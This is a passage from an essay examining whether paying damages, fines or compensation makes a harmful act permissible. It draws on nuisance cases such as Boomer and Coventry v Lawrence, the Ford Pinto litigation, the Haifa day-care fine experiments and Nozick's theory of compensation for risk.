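A property rule gives the holder of a right the pressure that Bergan described. With an unconditional injunction, the neighbours could have demanded far more than $185,000, because closing the plant would have cost the company millions. This could be seen as extortion or as the ordinary advantage of owning something another person badly wants. The court removed that advantage, and the company kept whatever the plant was worth to it beyond the damages.

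Judge Matthew Jasen dissented, saying that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" and telling the company that it could go on harming its neighbours for a fee. He would have closed the plant unless the company ended the nuisance within 18 months. The state may take private land for public use if it compensates the owner, but Jasen did not consider a private company's profits a public use. He also expected the company to lose interest in cleaner methods once it had paid.

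Bergan, by contrast, had argued that the risk of paying damages would encourage research. He may have been right about plant owners whose neighbours had not yet sued. But Jasen had the better argument about this plant, because a single payment for all past and future damage does not shrink when the company installs a better filter. Yearly damages would have kept some of the incentive to reduce the harm.

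Paying damages did not give the company general permission to emit dust, however. Bergan pointed out that public health agencies could still go to court over it. The damages covered the lost value of the plaintiffs' land, and Jasen stressed that such fine dust also endangers public health. Other people in the Hudson Valley who breathed it received nothing from the judgment and gave up no claims under it.

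### From Shelfer to the speedway

English judges had been able to make similar orders since 1858, when Lord Cairns' Act let the Court of Chancery award damages in place of an injunction, but they were reluctant to do so. E-lawresources' *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* describes the leading case, in which an electricity company had damaged the structure of a house and disturbed the man living in it. The trial judge awarded only damages, but in 1895 the Court of Appeal reversed him and granted the injunction. Lord Justice Lindley denied that Parliament had meant to create "a tribunal for legalising wrongful acts". He said a wrong should not continue simply because the wrongdoer is able and willing to pay for it, and he made no exception for companies that supply the public with gas or water.

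Lord Justice A. L. Smith allowed exceptions. According to Estates Gazette, his test let a judge award damages instead of an injunction if the injury was small, money could measure it, a small payment would adequately compensate for it, and an injunction would be oppressive. By "small" he meant small for the person who suffers the injury. He wrote in *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Company* that a £15 loss of light might be considerable for a cottage, while ten times that sum might be trivial for a warehouse. The Albany company could probably have shown that an injunction would be oppressive, but it would have had trouble showing that $185,000 of damage to its neighbours' properties was small.

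The UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2014) made the English approach more flexible. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields moved into a bungalow in Suffolk in 2006, about 800 metres from a stadium and a motocross track, and sued over the noise two years later. The trial judge found a nuisance and limited the noise by injunction, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. The Supreme Court restored the injunction, though it stayed on hold because the bungalow had not yet been rebuilt after a fire.

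Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment, kept the injunction as the normal remedy and left it to the defendant to show why the judge should refuse one. But he thought judges had recently been too quick to grant injunctions without considering damages, and he allowed the trial judge to reconsider the remedy if the case came back. Boodle Hatfield's *Rights of light injunctions sent to Coventry?*, a law firm's comment on the decision, notes that the court criticised "slavish" use of the 1895 test. Judges may now award damages even when a case fails one of the test's four conditions, and they may take the public interest into account.

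The UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2015), a later judgment about the legal bills, gives the sums. The couple received £20,750 in damages. Their bungalow was worth less than £400,000, and continued noise would have reduced its value by at most £74,000. Their own lawyers' basic charges for the trial and two appeals came to about £615,000, before success fees and insurance. That is about eight times the largest estimated loss in the bungalow's value, and a judge might prefer to award damages and end the dispute when legal costs are so high relative to what is at stake.

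The stadium and the track both had planning permission. Lord Neuberger held that a planning authority should not be able to take away a landowner's right to object to a nuisance without compensating her, so the permission did not make the noise lawful against the neighbours. But a court could treat it as a reason to award damages instead of an injunction, which might have made it cheaper to continue the noise. The court also confirmed that someone who creates a noise nuisance for 20 years without interruption can acquire a right to continue it without paying.

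Lord Sumption would have gone further and made damages the usual remedy. He thought the older reasoning took an unduly moralistic view of disputes. *An unduly moralistic approach to disputes*, an academic article on the case, takes its title from that remark. It describes damages in this setting as, in one sense, a "compulsory purchase" of the claimant's rights. It adds that an injunction can be less intrusive, because the two sides can still bargain afterwards, whereas damages for the future are final. The article also discusses Sumption's use of the word "dispute". Money may be a sensible way to settle a dispute between two people who want to use their land in incompatible ways, but if one of them is committing a wrong, the same payment looks much more like a licence.

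### The Pinto and punitive damages

Courts can also prevent compensation from becoming a price by ordering a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the conduct and deter others from it. Punitive damages are a penalty, but they are not a fine because they usually go to the victim.

The best-known American example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car struck it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The appeal court cited evidence that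 changes costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

The appeal court worried that a manufacturer might find it more profitable to treat compensation as a cost of doing business than to fix a defect. For example, a company might have to spend $15 million to fit its cars with safer fuel tanks, but expect to pay $10 million to people burned in crashes if it doesn't. If compensation is all it has to pay, it saves $5 million by leaving the tanks as they are.

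Some economists would use punitive damages only to make up for victims who never sue, much as a higher fine can make up for violations that go undetected. On that view, the payment is still a correctly calculated price. But Grimshaw also had to show malice, which included a conscious disregard of the danger to other people. An increase to make up for missing lawsuits would apply equally to a company that was merely careless. The malice requirement makes sense if the court was condemning a decision to endanger people, which compensation alone would not have done.

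The reduced award of $3.5 million was still a modest sum for Ford. The court refused to accept that paying compensation entitled Ford to sell cars with a dangerous fuel tank, but a company could budget for an occasional award of that size, much as managers budget for fines in Easterbrook and Fischel's account.

Popular accounts of the case usually centre on a Ford memo that the magazine *Mother Jones* published in 1977. In it, Ford valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, about $49.5 million in all. It estimated that fitting an $11 safety device to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. Many readers concluded that Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of paying its victims and had decided not to fix it.

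The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Ford prepared the analysis for the federal car-safety regulator in 1973, when the Pinto was already on the road. It concerned a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over, not rear collisions, and it covered vehicles from every manufacturer. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society and had nothing to do with lawsuits. The memo is therefore poor evidence that Ford put a price on burning Pinto drivers. The appeal court had other evidence, including a Ford report that recommended delaying better tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

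### Whether a duty to pay implies a right to take

Calabresi and Melamed describe a liability rule as a way of protecting a right. Coleman and Kraus find this puzzling, because the rule lets a factory owner fill her neighbour's garden with smoke at a price he did not choose, even if he has a right to clean air. Her payment may leave him as well off as before, but he has lost control over what happens to him, and many people think that control is what a right is for.

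On one view, an order to pay damages can serve either of two purposes, and a judge could order the same amount for both. The payment may be part of a lawful taking, in which case a person who takes and pays in full has respected the owner's right. But if the taking was wrong because the owner hadn't agreed beforehand, the damages repair only some of the harm, and the injured person still has a complaint after receiving the full amount.

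Like Cooter, Coleman and Kraus find it plausible that a careful company may blast rock as long as it pays for the damage. But they think it "ludicrous" to say that a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian makes the driving legitimate by paying the hospital bills. The law also imposes punitive damages or criminal penalties for some deliberate injuries, which would make no sense if compensation were always enough.

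The judge and economist Richard Posner offered a way around the puzzle. He thought that people consent to changes that leave nobody worse off, which seems to imply that an injured person who accepts full compensation has consented after the fact. Coleman and Kraus reply that a victim could then refuse consent only by refusing the money. If a pedestrian demanded payment because a driver had wronged her, cashing the cheque would mean agreeing that he had not wronged her.

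They also challenge economists who define a right as a guarantee of a certain level of well-being. These economists want to condemn reckless driving because its harms outweigh its benefits. But if a pedestrian's right only guarantees her well-being, a driver who compensates her fully has given her everything she could claim. To say that he violated her right, the economists have to admit that it included something besides the money.

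A duty to pay damages does not by itself show that the payer was free to do the harm, or that he did wrong. That depends on what else the law does. In the Suffolk case, the £20,750 compensated the couple for noise they had already endured and gave the racing operators no right to make more. If the judge had later awarded up to £74,000 instead of the injunction, paying it would have given the operators the right to continue. In Albany, the court's order explicitly exchanged payment for that right.

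Coleman and Kraus leave open which purpose damages should serve in a given case. They think the answer depends on what a legal system is for, and a society that cares mainly about total wealth will allow more forced sales than one that cares mainly about people's control over their own lives. Damages also do little to address risk that causes no harm. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone normally owes no damages to the people he passed, although he endangered them all.

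A legal right to take and pay would not make every taking morally permissible. Coleman and Kraus imagine a legal system in which a torture victim has only a claim to compensation. A torturer who pays in full has satisfied that claim, but the torture was still morally wrong.

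## Experiments on whether a charge makes people feel permitted

Hart expected very small fines to make people feel free to break a rule as long as they paid. Since the late 1990s, researchers have looked for this effect in day-care centres, laboratories and surveys. Many counted how often people misbehaved, which is only indirect evidence, because someone who breaks a rule more often after a fine is introduced may think that paying makes it acceptable, or may simply have learned that the punishment is light.

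### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known of these experiments, which took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. The researchers recorded late pickups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres post a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine.

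| Average late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (during the fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents still came on time. The six centres had 202 children, or about 168 pickups per centre in a five-day week, so late pickups rose from roughly 5% of the total to 10%. The fine was also close to what a babysitter would have charged for the extra time, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

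One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that the fine turned lateness into a purchase, but they put a different explanation first. The popular account of the study gives the purchase explanation. According to that account, parents had thought of the waiting teacher as doing them a kindness, and they didn't want to take advantage of her. Once there was a charge, they saw her waiting as a service they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty.

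Their other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract gave the closing time but did not mention what would happen to parents who missed it, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would expel the child. The fine removed that worry, because an owner who responds to lateness by charging 10 shekels probably won't do anything worse. Gneezy and Rustichini describe this as a game in which an owner is either severe enough to expel a child or mild enough only to charge a fine. Parents can't tell which, so they keep their lateness low enough that neither kind of owner would act. Once the owner charges a fine, parents learn that the owner is mild. If being late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, they then come late as often as it suits them, and withdrawing the fine doesn't make the owner seem severe again.

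If the information explanation is right, the parents need not have felt permitted. A burglar who learns that a guard dog is harmless may break in more often without thinking he is allowed to.

The purchase explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. The teacher's waiting was a free favour again, so parents should have gone back to using it sparingly. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why they did not. The weekly figures also fit the information explanation well. Late pickups in the six centres averaged 6.5 in the first week of the fine, fewer than before, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks, as if parents were gradually testing how the centre would react. But a new attitude could also have spread slowly, especially since one more late parent hardly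 matters when the teacher is already waiting with another child.

Gneezy and Rustichini cite one of their own experiments to support the purchase explanation. They paid people 60 shekels to attend and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. People promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than people who heard nothing about extra money. This suggests that a tiny payment can change how people see a task, but the experiment tested a reward for effort, not a charge for misconduct. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their day-care data could not rule out either explanation.

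### Attempts to repeat the result

Gneezy and Rustichini's *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) described a similar experiment in ten centres, this time with records for each family. Lateness again rose in the six centres that introduced a 10-shekel fine, and rose further when they dropped it. It increased most among the families who had been late most often before the fine.

If guilt had kept the punctual parents on time, one might expect their behaviour to have changed most when the fine relieved that guilt. But they may have had no reason to be late, so the pattern doesn't settle the question. The follow-up also reported that the centres' association recommended either no fine or a fine of 10 shekels. Some parents may therefore have already known the usual punishment, in which case they would have learned less from the notice.

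Metcalf and colleagues (2020) did not reproduce the Haifa result in two surveys on MTurk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. One survey was about collecting a child from day care and the other about reporting income for tax. In both, people expected to break the rules less when there was a fine, and as much as before once the fine ended. The answers gave little support to either of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations.

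These surveys are weaker evidence than the original study because the participants estimated how late they might be without actually collecting children, as Kim (2023) points out in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* They also had only a few minutes to react to a fine, whereas the parents in Haifa took about a month. Most people expect fines to deter, and the participants may have been reporting that expectation. Still, the surveys are a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law about fines.

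In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup examined whether a payment leads people to see a prohibition as a permission with a price. According to Kim, their participants did a task that took real effort, and the results were mixed. Fines reduced effort among people with a strong concern for others. This is called crowding out, in which attaching a payment to an act weakens a moral or social motive, so it can only affect people who already have such a motive.

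Both day-care experiments used a fine that parents paid privately with their monthly bill. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014), in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, tested whether the presentation of a fine matters. They told people who had signed up for an experiment that they would be fined for arriving late. They described the fine as either compensation or punishment, and said they would collect it either in public or in private. People were more punctual than those who faced no fine only when the fine was described as punishment or was to be paid in public. In a second study, which used imagined cases, describing a fine as compensation weakened people's sense that the offence was wrong more than describing it as punishment did.

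The compensatory fine in the punctuality experiment didn't help, a milder result than the doubling of lateness in Haifa. Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a Nudge Is (Not) Enough*, also studied punctuality, along with cooperation in a large group game, and found that financial incentives worked. Together, these experiments suggest that a fine usually deters people or does nothing, and that it backfires under conditions researchers don't yet fully understand.

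### The same dumping under six kinds of payment

Feldman and Teichman thought the Haifa fine was a poor model for most legal payments. Parents were certain to pay it, and the money went to the day-care centre that had suffered from their lateness (although the teacher who waited received nothing extra), whereas many public fines are uncertain and go to the state. Feldman and Teichman therefore varied the timing, certainty and recipient of a payment in their survey about a fertilizer factory, but kept the dumping and the amount (100,000 shekels) the same.

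Besides the groups that read about a licence fee or a guaranteed fine, one group read about having to pay the neighbouring factory in advance. Others read that the neighbour would sue after the dumping, or that it might, and the last group read about a fine that might not be imposed. Every group rated the decision from 1 to 10.

| Payment | How unethical | How unlawful | How ready to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
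| Licence fee to the state, in advance | 4.59 | 3.42 | 5.03 |
| Payment to the neighbour, in advance | 4.17 | 3.74 | 6.12 |
| Damages to the neighbour, certain | 5.04 | 5.23 | 5.70 |
| Damages to the neighbour, uncertain | 6.40 | 6.34 | 4.77 |
| Fine to the state, certain | 6.12 | 8.19 | 3.94 |
| Fine to the state, uncertain | 7.06 | 8.45 | 4.41 |

Students were more willing to produce the fertilizer when the money went to the neighbour (an average of 5.48) than when it went to the state (4.46). They were also more willing when they paid in advance (5.53) than when they might have to pay afterwards (4.59). Feldman and Teichman conclude that people are also more willing when payment is certain, but their tests don't show this clearly. When students were certain to have to pay afterwards, the average was 4.81, which did not differ significantly from either 5.53 or 4.59. With the fine, making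 payment uncertain raised the average slightly.

The form of the payment had little effect on students' stated readiness to dump. Who received the money accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers, and timing and certainty together for about 2%. Timing and certainty had a larger effect on how students judged the dumping, accounting for 11% of the variation in how unethical it seemed and 29% of the variation in how unlawful it seemed.

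The groups who expected to pay damages read only that the neighbour would or might sue, so they had to judge for themselves whether the dumping was forbidden. Those told that the neighbour would sue gave an average rating for unlawfulness of 5.23, near the middle of the scale. This matches the ambiguity that Coleman and Kraus found in damages. But the students' answers varied widely, so the average may reflect disagreement among them more than individual doubt.

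Outside this survey, people don't always treat damages as a price. Hoeppner, in *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, notes earlier research showing that people tend to keep their agreements even when they would be somewhat better off breaking them and paying compensation.

### Paying before and paying after

Teixeira's taking game seems to contradict the factory survey, because paying in advance made people behave better. The 201 participants played online for real money. In half of the rounds, anyone who took points from another person lost 100 points, worth 50 pence. One group had to agree to pay before taking anything, while the other chose how much to take and paid afterwards.

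With the advance payment, the share of cases in which players took points fell from about 80% to 65%. With the later payment, it fell only from 81% to 75%. But in both groups, the people who still took points took more of them than before.

Teixeira designed the rounds to check that these people were not just recovering the cost of the charge. Suppose a player has 100 points, the other person has 800 and there is no charge. Taking 350 leaves both with 450. If the player instead starts with 200 points and pays a 100-point charge, they have 100 left and the same choices as before, so someone who cares only about how much each person ends up with should again take 350. But players who kept taking points took about 25 more when they paid in advance and 15 more when they paid afterwards. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

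The players' beliefs about one another followed the same pattern. With a charge in place, they thought others would find it less appropriate to take anything, but more appropriate to take a large amount. Teixeira sums up the attitude as "if you do, you should make the most of it". So the same charge discouraged some people and made others less restrained. Overall, the advance payment reduced the average amount taken by about 28 points, while the later payment made no reliable difference. The difference between the two effects was only marginally significant.

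The flat charge may have contributed to this, since taking 400 points cost no more than taking 10. The Haifa fine was also flat, so a parent who was already eleven minutes late could stay away until half past four at no extra charge.

An advance payment may make people feel permitted when it comes with somebody's agreement, which would reconcile the game with the factory survey. The factory owner's payment bought a state licence or went to the neighbour who would bear the loss, and Feldman and Teichman suggest that paying an individual in advance implies consent. In Teixeira's game, the 100 points went to nobody, and the person losing money had no say. Players in the advance group were also asked directly whether they wanted to pay to take someone else's points, and some may have disliked saying yes.

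This reconciliation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in other ways. Feldman and Teichman asked about an imaginary factory, while Teixeira's players kept what they took. Teixeira also called both charges a "price" to avoid the moral weight of the words "fee" and "fine". The game therefore isolates the effect of when people pay, but it can't show what happens when an authority condemns the act.

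### Offering money to the people at risk

Unlike the experiments so far, which tested how a payment affects the person who pays it, a survey published in 1997 by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee examined how it affects the people who would bear a danger. They interviewed residents of a Swiss village that was a possible site for storing nuclear waste. About half said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident, only about a quarter said they would.

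This is hard to explain if consent is simply for sale, because the money should have persuaded some residents and put off none. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that residents had seen accepting the store as a civic duty and that the offer crowded out this motive. The offer might also have made residents suspect that the store was more dangerous than they had thought, but Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this and found little sign of it. Some residents may have regarded the money as a bribe. The offer was hypothetical, but it concerned a real proposal for the residents' own village.

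Paying people for a public-spirited act does not always crowd out their willingness to do it. Teixeira mentions the old hypothesis that paying blood donors would reduce donations. A 2008 test had mixed results, with a fall among women. The Swiss survey shows that a payment can make people less willing to accept a risk they might have accepted for nothing, but it doesn't show that compensation always reduces consent.

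### What onlookers think of paid pollution

A company that pays to pollute might also seem less blameworthy to others, which would weaken public pressure on it. Yuval Feldman and Oren Perez found some evidence for this in 2009. As Kim describes their experiment, Israeli participants felt less outrage at pollution under a tax than under traditional regulation, and were less willing to help enforce the rules. But the company in the tax case had paid what it owed, while the companies in the other cases had broken the law, and participants may have been reacting to that difference.

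*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people judged the same act more harshly when they heard that it was illegal. If a study compares a company that pays a pollution tax with one that breaks a pollution limit, any difference in judgment is therefore probably due at least in part to illegality. To find out whether payment makes pollution seem acceptable, researchers need to compare a company that pays the tax with one that obeys the limit.

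Kim tested whether paying makes pollution seem more acceptable in an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans. They all read about malzene, an invented pollutant that causes asthma. Different groups read that malzene was subject to a legal limit, a tax on each ton or a market in pollution permits, and another group read that it was unregulated. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read about the limit rated the moral badness of malzene pollution at 62.9 on average. The average was 67.2 with the tax and 64.0 with the permits, so there was no sign that paying made pollution seem more acceptable.

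Kim then described a company that released ten tons of malzene and obeyed the rules. In the limit group, 44% of people thought it was a bad actor, compared with 58% in the tax group and 65% in the permit group, even though a limit also permits pollution and the company pays nothing for what it releases below the limit. Kim attributes this to two opposing reactions. People took a legal limit as a stronger sign that the government disapproved of malzene, but those who read about a tax or permits were more likely to think that the government should be doing more. Of all participants, 82% thought any market in pollution was wrong.

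The study counts against Sandel's worry that a fee removes the stigma from pollution, at least for people who have just learned of the rules. Kim acknowledges that attitudes might change after people have lived with the rules for years. We also can't learn from it how the polluters themselves feel. In *Instrument choice and motivation*, participants in an experiment chose between money and real carbon dioxide emissions. Taxes crowded out their own motivation to avoid emissions, but emission standards did not. A 2020 experiment that Kim cites found no significant difference in emissions between people who faced a "price" and people who faced a "fine".

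San Diego's express lanes offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Until 1996 only cars with passengers could use them, and about 15% of the cars in them broke the rule. The city then let lone drivers use the lanes for a fee. Afterwards about 3% of the cars had a lone driver who hadn't paid, and more people shared cars. Selling permission to some drivers evidently didn't lead the rest to ignore the rule. But Kim notes that the fee was about $2 and the fine over $200, so paying had become the sensible choice for anyone tempted to cheat, and the police may also have been enforcing the rule more strictly.

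### From late parents to large companies

None of these experiments involved a company that could cause a catastrophe. The factory survey comes closest to a business decision, but its participants were students, and the dumping they read about endangered nobody's health. Feldman and Teichman warn against applying their results to bodily injury or to harm spread over many people. They think people might be less willing to see a payment as settling the matter when no single victim can receive it.

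Payment was also more certain in Haifa, where a late parent paid every time and could learn within a few weeks how the centre would respond. A company that takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster will usually avoid one, and will then pay nothing if it owes money only for harm it causes. It can't learn from repeated experience what a catastrophe would cost, and a large enough one would cost more than the company owns.

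It is also unclear how much moral motivation a company has to lose. Thomas and Diamantis (2022), two American legal scholars, write that corporations already see criminal sanctions as "mere costs of doing business". If a particular company does see them that way, a fine has little moral motivation to crowd out, and the main question is whether the fine is large enough. But people inside the company can still have scruples. Suppose an engineer objects to skipping a safety test because doing so could endanger the public. Her manager may find it easier to overrule her if the budget already contains $1 million for the fine, since the argument is then about money. The experiments make this plausible but don't show how often it happens, because they tested individuals who decided alone and paid the charge themselves.

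The information explanation may carry over better, since it doesn't depend on anybody's conscience. A company that is unsure how a government will react to a breach may be careful for fear of a drastic response. A law that sets a maximum fine of $1 million could reassure the company much as the notice reassured the parents. The effect would probably be weaker, because large companies have lawyers who study what the authorities can do, and a company could still worry about lawsuits and its reputation. It would also depend on what else the law allows. Parents in Haifa had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, but an AI company in Europe knows that the Commission can also take its model off the market.

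## Whether compensation makes imposing a risk permissible

People who feel free to do something because they have paid for it may be mistaken. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known attempt to work out when they are right. The book defends a state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Nozick treats each person's rights as a boundary around that person's body and property. Others may cross the boundary with consent, as a surgeon does with a willing patient. In Chapter 4, Nozick asks why anybody should forbid crossing it without consent if the victim receives full compensation.

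Nozick defines full compensation as a payment that leaves victims no worse off, in their own view, than if the act had never happened. A court award of $30,000 would not have fully compensated the factory owner's neighbour, who would have accepted no less than $60,000. But Nozick expects victims to take sensible steps to limit their losses. If someone knocks a hole in a roof and the owner leaves it open through a wet winter, the payment covers only what a prudent owner would have lost.

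### Why forbid an act that leaves the victim no worse off?

Thieves and other wrongdoers often escape, so having to pay only when caught may not deter them. This is a reason to punish people who hide or refuse to pay, but it doesn't explain why the law should forbid anything to someone who pays willingly.

Nozick's next answer is that requiring only full compensation divides the gains from crossing a boundary unfairly and arbitrarily. Suppose a crossing is worth $100 to the person who does it, and $40 would leave the victim exactly as well off as if it had not happened. If the two had bargained beforehand, they might have settled on $70, which would leave each of them $30 better off. Under the compensation rule, the violator pays $40 and keeps the entire gain of $60, while the victim gains nothing, like a seller forced by law to accept the lowest price he would take.

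The law could require the violator to pay $70 instead, which Nozick calls market compensation. But unless the two actually negotiate, nobody knows what price they would have agreed on. They might have settled on $55 or $90, and Nozick knew of no theory of fair prices for choosing between these figures. Still, this objection is only about the amount of compensation. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, replies that making the violator pay somewhat more would easily fix the unfairness, and that the argument does not restore a ban on crossing the boundary without consent.

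Nozick also argues from fear that some acts should be forbidden even if victims would be compensated. He imagines a man who hears that an acquaintance slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks the money well worth the injury. If someone then told the man that he might break his arm in the next month, and would pay him $2,000 if he did, the man would probably spend the month in dread. An attacker could compensate his victim for the dread as well as the broken arm. But if the law let anyone break arms on these terms, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and no particular attacker would owe them compensation because none would have caused their fear. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in forbidding assault outright. The argument does not apply to every boundary crossing, since people who know that someone may take their car and fully compensate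 them won't be afraid.

It is odd that people fear something that will leave them no worse off. Nozick points out that the man would be afraid even if he were offered $500 more than full compensation. He thinks people fear the painful part of what may happen to them, regardless of the compensation that comes with it. He also concedes that people who grew up among random attacks might get used to them, and then fear would not be a very deep explanation of why the law forbids assault. This concession damages his argument, because assault would hardly become acceptable in a town whose residents had stopped fearing it.

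Sobel adds that libertarians can't rely on fear alone to explain why an assault is wrong even if the victim is fully compensated. In a society that obliges nobody to rescue strangers, people may reasonably fear dying at the bottom of a well, yet libertarians don't think this fear entitles them to rescue or compensation. Nozick can answer that an assault, unlike a failure to rescue, crosses a boundary. But if full compensation would otherwise make the crossing permissible, fear alone would have to make it wrong.

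Money can't repair some harms. Paying a dead man's family does not leave him as well off as he was, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to pay. So a rule that permits killing only if the killer fully compensates the victim permits no killing, because nobody can meet the condition. Other harms could be compensated in principle, but for more money than the person who caused them has, and he may not find this out until the harm is done.

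### When payment can replace consent

If these reasons always prevailed, the law would forbid every crossing to which the victim had not agreed. Nozick thinks that would be too strict. Punishing accidents would make life insecure for even the most careful people. Sometimes nobody knows in advance whom to ask, as with road accidents. In other cases, reaching the only person who could agree would cost more than the act is worth, for example because he is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence.

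Nozick therefore lets payment replace consent only when consent is impossible or very expensive to obtain, the act is not of a kind that spreads fear, and its benefits are great enough. The first condition is not met just because the victim would refuse. In this respect his permission is narrower than a liability rule, which can let a factory carry on over its neighbours' objections.

Nozick also argues that convenience alone does not justify acting first and compensating the victim later. Suppose finding the victim and negotiating beforehand would cost $60, but settling afterwards would cost only $50. The most efficient policy would let the person go ahead and pay later. Nozick rejects that policy for acts with only marginal benefits, because it uses people as means to others' ends and leaves their plans open to arbitrary interruption. He admits that he has no precise principle for deciding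 when the benefits are great enough.

His remarks on pollution are looser. Aircraft noise may continue, he writes, if passengers gain more from it than people living near the airport lose, and if those who benefit actually pay. Airlines might soundproof the houses and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. He does not ask whether anyone could have sought the homeowners' agreement first, although an airport's neighbours are easy to find. If pollution costs each of 200 million Americans 20 cents, the total is $40 million, but no individual would go to court over 20 cents, so he suggests letting law firms sue on everyone's behalf.

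### Risks that may harm nobody

A risky act may never cross anyone's boundary, so it is unclear whether there is anything to compensate. Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself. One approach sets a limit on the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. With a limit of $1, a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a $500 bicycle would be acceptable, since the expected harm is 50 cents, but a one-in-100 chance would not.

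This approach doesn't suit a theory of natural rights, which holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the certain loss of a penny is a violation, the limit can't be higher than a penny, and the 50-cent risk to the bicycle is far above it. Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line. He also saw that whether a risk is permissible depends on more than its size. A railway may endanger a passer-by as much as someone who plays Russian roulette on him with a gun that has very many chambers. A society can allow the railway and forbid the game because trains are valuable, whether or not anyone pays the passer-by.

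He considers three ways to treat a risky act. We can illustrate them with the man who tips a toxic chemical into a river, exposing each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of illness. Suppose $1 million would fully compensate a person for the illness, and $1 would compensate each person for the risk.

| Rule | If nobody falls ill | If one person falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the act | He faces punishment | He faces punishment and owes $1 million |
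| Permit it if he compensates those harmed | He owes nothing | He owes $1 million |
| Permit it if he compensates everyone exposed | He owes $1 to each person, $1 million in all | He owes the same $1 million |

The two permissive rules are more similar than they seem, because people can roughly convert one form of compensation into the other. If everyone downstream puts the $1 into a common fund, the fund can pay one person who falls ill. There is about a 26% chance that two or more people will fall ill, which would leave the fund short, but an insurer that covered many such rivers could spread the losses. Conversely, someone with a right to collect $1 million if she falls ill could sell that right to a company today for up to $1.

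When the risk is of death, paying everyone exposed has the advantage that people receive the money while they are alive. It also fits the idea that imposing a risk itself crosses a person's boundaries. But it is difficult to work out who endangers whom and by how much.

Nozick does not say exactly when each rule applies. Acts that each carry too small a risk to frighten anyone may be frightening together, but he thinks it would be too strict to ban all of them. He also thinks some acts are so risky that anyone may stop them. His example is a man who enforces his own rights by a very unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves to find out who is guilty. Others may stop him even if he does this only once in ten years, which is too seldom to cause general fear. So for serious risks, Nozick ends up relying on the danger to the potential victim rather than on public fear.

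He is also troubled by people who could not pay compensation if they harmed someone. Forbidding risky acts by anyone without enough money or insurance to cover the possible harm would leave poor people with little freedom, and many of those acts would never have hurt anyone. Allowing the acts leaves other people to bear any harm that goes uncompensated.

### Paying people not to take risks

Nozick's solution to this problem reverses the usual direction of payment. A driver with epilepsy is more likely than others to cause a crash, though he might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Forbidding him to drive makes other people safer but leaves him paying for taxis in a society that depends on cars. Nozick's "principle of compensation" requires the people made safer to compensate him for this disadvantage.

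People would not owe anything to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using a profitable but dangerous process. Nozick first tries to explain how these cases differ from a ban on driving by saying that almost everyone drives, whereas few people play roulette or use that process. But roulette is also a way of having fun and the process is a way of earning a living, and almost everyone does both of those things. He therefore asks whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other good ones is not disadvantaged in this sense. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks he might have a claim to compensation.

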